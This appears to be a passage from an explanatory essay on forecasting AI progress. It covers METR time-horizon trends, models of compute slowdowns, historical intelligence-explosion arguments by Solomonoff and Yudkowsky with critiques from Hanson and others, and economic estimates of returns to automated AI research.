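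The objection is convincing against Cotra's median date, which depended on estimates that could easily have been wrong by many orders of magnitude. It is weaker against the broader claim that large increases in computing power would produce much more capable AI, which has held up well. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a LessWrong reply to Alexander, accepts neither the estimate nor the method. It argues that estimating the required computation was the hard part of the forecast and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

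### From computation to time horizons

More recent forecasts start from what AI can already do, so they don't need to compare it with a brain. The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates the horizon. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays professionals to attempt most of them. It then fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

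In 2025 METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170. The table also shows when the 50% time horizon would reach a month of work (167 hours), starting from the 5.3 hours that METR measured for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Reaching 167 hours would require a 31-fold increase, or about five doublings.

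| Trend since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Annual growth factor, new tasks | One-month horizon reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 | February 2027 |

METR's trend since 2019 combines new measurements with old ones for models released before 2023. The doubling time since 2023, measured with the new tasks, has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. METR gives no interval for the trend since 2024, which covers the shortest period and is the riskiest to extend.

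The longer trend has already proved too slow. In early 2026, Cotra noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that this trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and judged forecasts made a month earlier much too conservative. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

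The doubling time is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at a doubling time of 131 days.

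However, a doubling of the time horizon does not always represent the same improvement. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may have made the trend look faster. This does not explain the later growth in METR's estimates, which rose from 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling every 113 days.

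Success on METR's tasks may also be weak evidence of ability at ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If that ratio stayed constant, horizons on real work would trail the extrapolations by about five doublings, or less than two years at 131 days per doubling. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted, and a difference in growth rates would delay later milestones by much more.

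### What happens if compute growth slows

METR's trend is a line through past results, so it cannot show what would happen if developers stopped adding computing power so quickly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model to answer that question. Let Y be the time horizon, C the computation used for training, E the computation used for experiments, and A the efficiency of algorithms. The model has two equations:

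Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, with β and λ positive.

In the first equation, the time horizon depends only on effective compute. The second describes research, where more experiment compute speeds up algorithmic progress and a larger β means each further improvement is harder to find. If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate.

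The model also assumes that training and experiment compute remain fixed shares of the total computing power spent on research and development. Write γ for the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Then

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of total R&D compute.

Growth rates here are logarithmic, measured in units such as orders of magnitude per year. Whitfill and colleagues observed that time horizons and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates until 2025. If so, γ must be constant, and the time horizon is a power law in effective compute. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 14 months.

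*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a mechanism that would make time horizon a power law in training compute. Suppose a task consists of n independent steps and the AI fails each with probability ε. It completes the task half the time when n is about 0.69/ε, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 138 at 0.5%. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task the AI can complete. Error rates tend to fall as a power of training compute, so the time horizon would rise as a power of compute. This mechanism does not account for real agents' ability to notice and correct mistakes.

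Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms and differ only in the amount of training. They estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. After they adjusted for inefficient choices of model size and data, a single value of γ, about 0.45, explained 95% of the variation within the families. At that value, doubling training compute with fixed algorithms would lengthen the time horizon by about 37%. The relationship levelled off slightly for the largest models, and two families are not much evidence.

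One forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. In those projections, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend predicts. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown. For example, if the growth rate halved in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would arrive one year late, and one due in 2032 four years late.

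Diminishing returns to training would lengthen the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, to match the levelling-off in their data, the delay to a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

The most disputable assumption is that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute and not on the number or speed of researchers. This rules out any forecast in which AI speeds up its own development through better software alone. Whitfill and colleagues also sketched a version that includes human researchers. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6 times a year, halving the growth of compute slowed time-horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. This small difference depends on staff growth continuing as before and would be larger if AI greatly increased research labour.

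Slower compute growth delays AI milestones much less if algorithms can improve without additional compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that algorithmic progress accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons, and compute for the rest. If algorithmic progress continued at the same rate, halving the growth of compute would slow time-horizon growth by 27%. A doubling time of 196 days would become 268 days, compared with 392 if time-horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth.

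Recent data fit strict proportionality poorly. A fall in the doubling time from 196 days to 131 would require compute to grow 1.5 times as fast, measured in orders of magnitude per year. Yet Epoch AI fits a single growth rate to the compute used in frontier training runs since 2020, and OpenAI's total compute grew by about the same factor in 2025 as in 2024. One possible explanation is that developers shifted compute towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending and could no longer expand faster than total spending.

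## The view that faster researchers shorten the doubling time in proportion

If research becomes k times as fast, the simplest conversion shortens a doubling time of T to T/k. Supporters of proportional conversion add that once AI does the research, faster computers speed up the researchers, which shortens the next doubling, so the growth rate itself keeps rising. In the purest version, the labour, research and progress speed-ups are equal, because only the researchers' thinking limits the rate of progress.

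### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff put this feedback into equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), which listed seven milestones, A to G. Milestone A was the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the modern phase of AI research began. Milestone B was a general theory of problem solving, which Solomonoff considered the main bottleneck and placed anywhere from 1 to 50 years away. Within five or ten years after B, he expected a machine that could usefully work on improving itself (C) and one that could read almost any English text (D). A few years later, he expected a machine that could solve problems about as well as a person in fields such as mathematics and science (E).

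The last two milestones concern the size of the research community. Copying a trained machine is cheap, so about ten years after E there could be ten thousand copies, with roughly the capacity of all the world's computer scientists (F). Milestone G was a machine with many times that capacity. To estimate the wait from F to G, let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, starting at 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

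dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c.

The first equation says that spending adds researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. The second contains the proportional assumption: the price of computing falls at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. In 1985 Solomonoff took the price to be halving every four years, so A is (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. A community twice as large halves the price in two years. Together the equations give

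dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

The rate at which c grows depends on the square of c, whereas in ordinary exponential growth the rate is proportional to the size itself. For any positive R, c becomes infinite at a finite date. With R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has.

| Spending rate R | Solomonoff's time to infinity | Exact solution |
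|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.0 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.4 years |

Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand brains' worth cost $100 billion. If that cost halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the "infinity point" around 2036. If computation per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, as Epoch AI recently estimated, the same equations give a wait of about six years instead of eleven.

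Growth seems slow for much of those eleven years. At R = 0.1 the community takes 5.3 years to double, 9.8 years to reach ten times its original size, and 10.9 years to reach a hundred times. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but still thought a hundredfold increase very likely. A community that large might produce a century's worth of inventions in a year.

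The equations also hold only if the price of computing can keep falling, which had so far required a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. In an afterthought, Solomonoff wrote that the hardware estimate might be 3 to 10 times too low, which would delay the start by 6 to 13 years. But he thought he had overestimated, by at least as much, the size of the machine needed to match the community. He expected a machine n times as large to be much more than n times as productive, because its parts can share information far more fully than separate scientists can.

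### Two years, one year, six months

In a better-known version of Solomonoff's argument, the artificial researchers become faster rather than more numerous. In November 1996 Yudkowsky announced a web page called *Staring into the Singularity*. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes the page's argument in full and traces it back to Solomonoff.

The argument starts from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. Since researchers produce the doublings, it takes this to mean two years of their work. If the researchers are AIs running on the computers, what counts is two years as they experience them. Two years after AIs match humans, their speed doubles. They then fit two years of work into one calendar year, and speed doubles again. The next doublings take six months, three months and so on:

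2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years.

The sum assumes that the researchers keep their old chips until a doubling is complete. Suppose instead that they move to faster chips as soon as these exist. At human speed, computing speed s grows at a continuous rate of (ln 2)/2, or 0.347 a year. Researchers running at speed s do s years of work in each calendar year, so the growth rate becomes 0.347s, and

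ds/dt = (ln 2 / 2) s².

Dividing by s² and integrating from s = 1 at t = 0 gives 1 − 1/s = (ln 2 / 2)t, which rearranges to

s = 1 / (1 − t/2.885).

If the researchers are upgraded continuously, their speed becomes infinite after 2/ln 2 years, or about 2.9 years. The four-year version is slower because the researchers stay at human speed for the first two years, even though computers are already 1.4 times as fast after one year. With continuous upgrades, the first doubling takes 1.44 years instead of two, which is 28% less, and each later doubling is also 28% shorter than in the four-year version.

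| Computing speed | Ordinary trend | Upgrade after each doubling | Continuous upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 2 years | 1.44 years |
| 4 | 4 years | 3 years | 2.16 years |
| 16 | 8 years | 3.75 years | 2.71 years |
| 1,024 | 20 years | 3.996 years | 2.88 years |
| Infinite | never | 4 years | 2.89 years |

For any initial doubling time D, the stepwise version reaches infinity after 2D and the continuous one after D/ln 2, or about 1.44D. With the 18-month doubling time often used for Moore's law, these times are 36 and 26 months.

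Physical limits rule out a literal infinity, but Hutter points out that today's computers are so far from those limits that the change could still be enormous. He also notes that Moore's law would in this case imply its own breakdown, through a speed-up rather than the slowdown most people expect.

The argument doesn't include a start date for the process. A copy of the page in a blog post by Papworth (2005), *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, gives 2021 as the year when computing speeds would match the brain, while a version quoted in 1998 gives around 2035. Both dates depend on estimates of the brain's computing power and share the problems of those estimates.

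### Objections from the history of computing

The economist Robin Hanson considered this view the closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, but found it fitted the past badly. In *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), he asked whose thinking is supposed to set the doubling time. If it is everyone's, computing hardware should have improved over the centuries as the population grew, yet for most of that time it did not improve at all. If it is hardware researchers' thinking, the doubling time should have shortened as their number grew. Hanson believed it had not, though he had no figures and asked readers for some. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers next year would double the pace of improvement.

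These objections are stronger against Solomonoff's equations, which use the number of researchers, than against Yudkowsky's argument, which is about their speed. Two researchers may duplicate each other's work or spend time coordinating, whereas one researcher working twice as fast does the same work in half the time. But if the field grew for decades while the doubling time stayed the same, each doubling must have taken more work than the last. Then "two years of work" is not a fixed amount, and diminishing returns are a problem for Yudkowsky's argument too.

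In the same discussion, Sullivan (1998) disputed the claim that unaided human minds had produced the historical trend. Engineers already used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next. Sullivan doubted that they could have built current chips without the previous ones, at least within two years. This feedback had therefore already produced exponential growth, and Sullivan saw no reason why the next step would make growth explosive.

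Yudkowsky (1998) replied that the passage illustrated positive feedback and did not describe a plausible scenario, because nothing justified an endless series of doublings. He still called it a "least-case argument", since it left out nanotechnology and any improvement in the quality of thought. Hanson answered that a scenario must survive criticism before it can serve as a lower bound. Six days after the first exchange, Yudkowsky agreed that the argument was worthless as a realistic model.

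### Faster tools and faster engineers

Ten years later, Yudkowsky (2008) returned to the point that chip engineers already use computers. *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares two investors who use earnings to buy a $10,000 bond. One spends the $500 it pays each year, so their income rises only once, by a fixed amount. The other keeps reinvesting the payments, so their income grows exponentially.

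Yudkowsky tests which investor chip-making resembles by imagining that Intel's engineers in 2008 had to use computers from 1998, or received sealed computers from 2018. He expects little change in either case, perhaps a doubling time of 19 or 17 months instead of 18, because he thinks computing power does not limit the engineers' work. He then imagines that the engineers are themselves software running on the chips, with robotic hands and sensors that speed up too. Chips from six doublings ahead would make them 64 times as fast, cutting the doubling time from 18 months to about nine days.

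Past data cannot show whether Moore's law depends on calendar time or on researchers' time. Human researchers have always thought at the same speed, so both versions of the law fit the data equally well. Yudkowsky prefers the version based on researchers' time because researchers cause the progress.

His method works for any trend, including one with interruptions. Suppose the engineers started running on chips in 2008, and their research would stall for ten years after twelve more years of work. By then they would be eight doublings ahead and 256 times as fast, so the ten-year stall would last about two weeks for everyone else.

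To compare tools and engineers on one scale, suppose that making computers s times as fast makes research s^p times as fast. If the engineers themselves run on the chips, p is 1. If only their desktop computers get faster, Yudkowsky's guess implies that a roughly hundredfold increase in speed (ten years of 18-month doublings) makes research 1.06 times as fast, so p is about 0.012. Computer speed still reaches infinity for any p above zero, after a time of D/(p ln 2). At D = 18 months, that takes 2.2 years for the engineers and 175 years for the tools. If the guess is right, better tools have almost no effect on the pace, as Yudkowsky argued.

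But a former Intel employee who posted as Jed, and had spent two years in process engineering, disputed it in the comments. He wrote that more computing power sped up progress roughly in proportion. Engineers needed realistic physical simulations to find the slowest paths through a chip, and better simulations let them design closer to the limits. Jed guessed that a design cycle might run hundreds of times faster on computers from ten years in the future. But much of the work of developing new manufacturing processes, which determine how many transistors fit on a chip, required physical experiments. Jed conservatively assumed that faster computers would not speed that up at all. Yudkowsky admitted he had not known how heavily Intel relied on physical simulation.

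Jed's account is one informed person's estimate, but it suggests that the line between tools and engineers is drawn in the wrong place. Computing power limited one part of the work, physical experiments limited another, and the engineers' thinking limited a third. Speeding up any one of these helps until another becomes the bottleneck.

It also creates a problem for the scenario in which engineers run on their own chips. According to Jed, design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, because the computers that simulated them had become faster too. Those computers became much faster relative to the engineers, an advantage that engineers lose if their own speed rises with the chips. If each generation is twice as complex and runs on computers twice as fast, a simulation that used to take a week still takes a week of calendar time. To engineers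 thinking 64 times as fast, the wait feels like more than a year. They could use more processors at once, but Jed wrote that software for large numbers of processors was hard to write and harder to change. The doubling time therefore shortens in proportion only if computing power for tests grows faster than the researchers' own speed, which is a stronger condition than running the researchers on the chips.

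### Some acceleration or proportional acceleration

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) repeats the series with an 18-month doubling time but says that one might not believe the numbers. He defends the more modest conclusion that researchers who can turn their results into faster thinking should progress substantially faster than the old trend.

Yudkowsky argues mainly from an extreme case. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and signals travel along them at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He infers that physics should allow a mind to think a million times as fast as a human. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he argues that it would be strange if that mind still took 18 months to design the next generation of computers.

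The thought experiment is convincing evidence against the idea that nothing would change. Proportional conversion requires the much stronger claim that 18 months would shrink to 47 seconds. No factory could build and test a chip in that time unless manufacturing had also become a million times as fast. The thought experiment is consistent with any speed-up between none and a factor of a million. Yudkowsky acknowledges that researchers may also need faster tools for handling and observing the physical world.

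Someone could still reply that progress gets harder as researchers get faster. Yudkowsky once asked Ray Kurzweil why a chart of computing power followed the same trend even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the brain's computing power. Kurzweil's impromptu answer seemed to be that Moore's law might become harder to sustain at the same rate as machines became better at solving problems. In the shrinking-intervals argument, each doubling would then take twice as much research as the one before, which would exactly cancel the researchers' rising speed and keep the doubling time at two years.

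Yudkowsky considers this an implausible coincidence. If difficulty had always risen so steeply, human engineers working at constant speed could not have produced exponential growth. If it began to rise only when AIs took over, the timing would need an explanation. But the first argument assumes that the amount of research stayed constant, and the same paper notes that Intel invested exponentially more researcher-hours in successive generations of processors. As Hanson's objection suggested, growing staff could have hidden growing difficulty. In Yudkowsky's favor, the paper adds that computing power doubled faster than the investment did, so difficulty may have risen too slowly to cancel the feedback. How fast each advance becomes harder has to be measured, because it cannot be inferred from the shrinking intervals.

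### Who would notice, and whether speed is intelligence

Even if computing speed rose without limit, it is unclear what else would rise with it. Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence quickly goes far beyond the human level. He imagines a society of software minds and asks what its members and the humans outside would observe.

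If all the extra computing power speeds up the minds and their virtual surroundings equally, the society's members notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. In the mathematical limit, an endless future for them fits into a finite time outside. Humans see the society speed up, and for a while they can record events and study them in slow motion, but they fall further behind until their recording equipment can't keep up. Hutter adds that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so an advanced society that stores its information efficiently might look like noise too, and neither group would then see an intelligence explosion.

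If the extra computing power creates more minds, no individual becomes faster. A larger society might produce more inventions per year, as in Solomonoff's equations, but Hutter finds no clear link between the number of people making a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

AI doing research on the physical world most resembles a mind that speeds up while its surroundings do not. Such a mind has more time to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it receives less information per hour of its own thinking. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what any mind can get from a limited amount of information. A researcher at 100 times human speed who waits a week for an experiment has almost two years to think about the last one, and the second year probably adds less than the first.

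Some problems also have a best solution. In tic-tac-toe, a simple program can learn to play perfectly, and a faster one can't play better. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it takes far too much computation, so a faster program can still play better. Hutter thinks the real world is much richer than chess, and he doubts that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence, though he can't rule it out.

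Yudkowsky also distinguishes speed from intelligence, but concludes that the speed argument understates what AI could do. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's, but a chimpanzee given four years can't do what a human does in one. Making researchers smarter might therefore matter more than making them faster. A larger change is conceivable for that reason, but there is no conversion factor for it, because nobody knows how much smarter a given amount of computing power would make researchers.

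The choice of scale can also create an explosion. Hutter considers a chess program whose intelligence I rises slowly and steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect play. If intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − I) instead, the same progress goes from 1 to infinity, and a rise in I from 0.998 to 0.999 doubles the score. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since the program plays only slightly better at 0.999 than at 0.998. A doubling of computing speed has a clear meaning because speed has a natural unit, operations per second. Intelligence has no such unit, so a forecaster must choose a scale before converting a doubling of speed into an amount of AI progress.

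## The view that each advance takes more research than the last

Yudkowsky's shrinking intervals depend on every doubling taking the same amount of research. Economists who study innovation usually expect later advances to take more, and they try to estimate how much more. If they are right, a one-off increase in research effort puts a technology ahead of where it would have been but doesn't permanently speed up its progress.

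### The growth equation

Let A be the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of AI algorithms, and R the research effort going into it. Whitfill and colleagues' model of algorithmic progress, in which experiment compute is the only research input, is a special case of an equation that goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β).

The constant δ only sets the units. λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6 ≈ 1.5). β again describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and effort stays constant, growth slows by a factor of about 1.4 each time A doubles. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find, and making research k times as fast permanently shortens the doubling time to T/k.

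The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research effort. As in Whitfill and colleagues' model, A grows r times as fast as research effort in the long run, so each doubling of effort brings r doublings of A.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2. Suppose also that effort doubles every 10.8 months, so algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months. AI then causes a one-time tenfold increase in effort, after which effort keeps growing at its old rate.

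| Time after the rise | Growth rate relative to the old one | Head start in A | Head start in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 4.0 | none | none |
| 1 year | 1.9 | 4.4 times | 1.6 |
| 2 years | 1.4 | 7.8 times | 2.2 |
| 5 years | 1.08 | 13.6 times | 2.8 |
| Eventually | 1 | 15.8 times | 3.0 |

Growth at first speeds up by a factor of 10^λ, or four. But researchers then reach the harder problems sooner, and growth falls back to its old rate. The lasting gain is a factor of 10^r in A, equal to three years of progress. A forecaster who treated the initial fourfold research speed-up as permanent would expect 27 doublings in five years. The equation gives 10.4, compared with 6.7 without the jump in effort.

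Multiplying effort by m once eventually gives a head start of r × log₂(m) × T, with T in years. A lasting speed-up requires effort to grow faster. To halve the nine-month doubling time permanently, effort would have to double every 5.4 months instead of every 10.8, which means growing by a factor of 4.7 a year instead of 2.2.

### When AI supplies the effort

The number of human researchers can't grow that fast for long, but the number of AI researchers might. Suppose AI does all the research and effort rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Replacing R with A in the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Doublings get shorter and progress accelerates if r is above 1, but they get longer and the acceleration fades if r is below 1.

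| r (with λ = 0.6) | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for the first ten doublings | Doubling time after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% longer | 12.5 years | 25 months |
| 1 | the same | 7.5 years | 9 months |
| 1.2 | 7% shorter | 5.6 years | 4.5 months |
| 2 | 19% shorter | 3.5 years | 1.1 months |

The two arguments from the previous section are special cases. Yudkowsky's series has λ = 1 and β = 0, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Kurzweil's reply, in which each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, has λ = 1 and β = 1, so r = 1 and doublings come at a constant pace.

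The long-run outcome depends on whether r is above or below 1, but this matters much less over a few doublings. Starting from a doubling time of nine months, the first three doublings take 30 months at r = 0.8 and 25 months at r = 1.2. For forecasts one or two years ahead, the initial speed-up is therefore more important to know than the exact value of r.

### Moore's law

Hanson argued in 1998, without figures, that a growing number of hardware researchers had not shortened the doubling time. Bloom, Jones and colleagues supplied the figures in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). They divided the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the wage of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could employ. From 1971 to 2014 this number rose 18-fold, while the density of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years.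 The 18-fold figure is unchanged in the version that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020.

The increase ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how one counts spending by conglomerates and by firms with other lines of research. For Intel alone it is 347-fold, but that mostly reflects the company's own growth, since Intel was small in 1971 and accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending.

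Hanson was therefore right that each doubling took more research than the last, but the increase was small. Density doubled about 21 times while effort doubled 4.2 times, so r was about 5, and each doubling took only 14% more effort than the one before. The 26-fold estimate still gives an r of 4.6. Yudkowsky's series starts with a two-year doubling and reaches infinity in 4 years. Adding 14% per doubling lengthens that to 4.7 years. Diminishing returns of this size would hardly slow the explosion he described, so the physical bottlenecks in chip-making remain the stronger objection.

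Other fields have had lower returns. Research productivity, which Bloom and colleagues define as the growth rate divided by effort, fell about 5% a year for seed yields. For the US economy as a whole, it has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, while effort rose 23-fold. In cancer research, the years of life saved per publication rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. Returns vary so much between fields that the figure for chips is a poor guide to software.

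Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main analysis. They note that economists have not agreed on a value, and that duplication probably matters more when research effort doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. Automation could quickly multiply AI research effort many times, so a λ inferred from decades of gradual growth may be too high for that case.

Some critics dispute the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, point out that the claim depends on defining ideas so that a constant flow of them produces exponential growth. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* asks why anyone would expect going from 32 million times the original density to 64 million to be as easy as the first doubling. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, a study of US firms over 46 years, finds that patents per researcher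 have risen. These objections to the word "ideas" are reasonable, but they make little difference to the conversion, which needs only the amount of research per doubling.

### Estimates of r for software

Researchers estimate r by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) did this for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production*. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, cite their results as 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a type of optimization), 1.4 for computer vision and 1.6 for programs that solve logic problems.

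*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, compares a new estimate with earlier ones, including two by Ho and Whitfill (2025) and a range by Eth and Davidson (2025).

| Estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
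| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson, several kinds of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, AI software after automation | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the ranges include 1, and the true uncertainty is probably wider. Tadepalli's central estimate of r divides efficiency growth of 2.5 times a year by staff growth of about 2.4 times a year at leading AI companies. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew about 23% a year, and using that rate would raise r to 4.4. Counting experiment compute as part of research effort would lower r to 0.8.

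Estimates of efficiency growth differ even more. Tadepalli averages four of them, which range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The lowest comes from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of the scale of training. If progress independent of scale were the only kind possible without more compute, r would be about 0.1.

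Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest a less pessimistic reading. Researchers may have found methods that work well at large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they could look for other methods. Past data can't settle this, because computing power grew throughout the period they cover.

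### Forethought's simulation

Davidson and Houlden, writing for the research organisation Forethought, simulate what happens after an AI company automates all of its research. They assume the company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. They also assume its computing power then stays constant, so all further progress comes from software.

The first input is the research speed-up on the day the AIs take over. In the simulation's version of the growth equation, research effort is the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. This form sets the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one can replace the other, to 1. Thinking 30 times as fast then speeds up research by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the speed by only a further 2.8, because they also duplicate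 one another's work. Together, these make research 15 times as fast. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI may already have found the easiest improvements.

The second input is r. Davidson and Houlden start from the estimate for computer vision and adjust it in five steps.

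| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value, training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run add to progress | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen in the years before full automation | 1.2 |

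Every step involves judgment, and several change r enough to determine whether it ends above 1. The first adjustment doubles r, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, r would end at about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden also estimate an r of 1 to 2 using only the efficiency of running AI. This estimate leaves out the last three adjustments, so it supports their median less than it seems to.

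The third input is how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude below its limit when AIs take over the research, and they lower r steadily to zero as it approaches that limit. They get this range by comparing AI training with human learning and guessing how much better than human learning an algorithm could be. They call the room left for improvement a massive remaining uncertainty.

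They ran the simulation many times with different inputs and measured the results in years of AI progress at the 2020–2024 rate.

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These figures count all AI progress, half of which Davidson and Houlden attribute to software. Three years of progress therefore takes six years' worth of software improvement. They say nobody should trust the exact numbers. They consider it plausible that progress over a year would be more than 10 times as fast, but not 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

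With every input at its median, the equations give about 26 doublings of software in the first year, compared with an earlier rate of four a year. That is a little over three years of AI progress. The doubling time starts at 11 days, falls to 10 after eight doublings, then rises to about a month by the end of the year. The feedback therefore barely accelerates research beyond its initial jump, but it keeps research from slowing quickly afterwards. If the AI researchers never improved, the equations would give about 10 doublings.

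Two variations left the main conclusion unchanged. Allowing for the time needed to retrain models made almost no difference. When the AI researchers were introduced gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%, though this version also used more optimistic values for r and for the limits of software. The simulation holds computing power constant, which makes it conservative. However, it also assumes that no human review or safety check slows the research, so its progress is faster than a real company's might be.

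### A speed-up without an explosion

If r is below 1, automation can still speed up progress for as long as computing power grows. More chips let a company run more AI researchers, and larger training runs make each one more productive, so research effort can grow faster than it did with human staff. Davidson estimates the size of this speed-up in *Speed-up calculator*.

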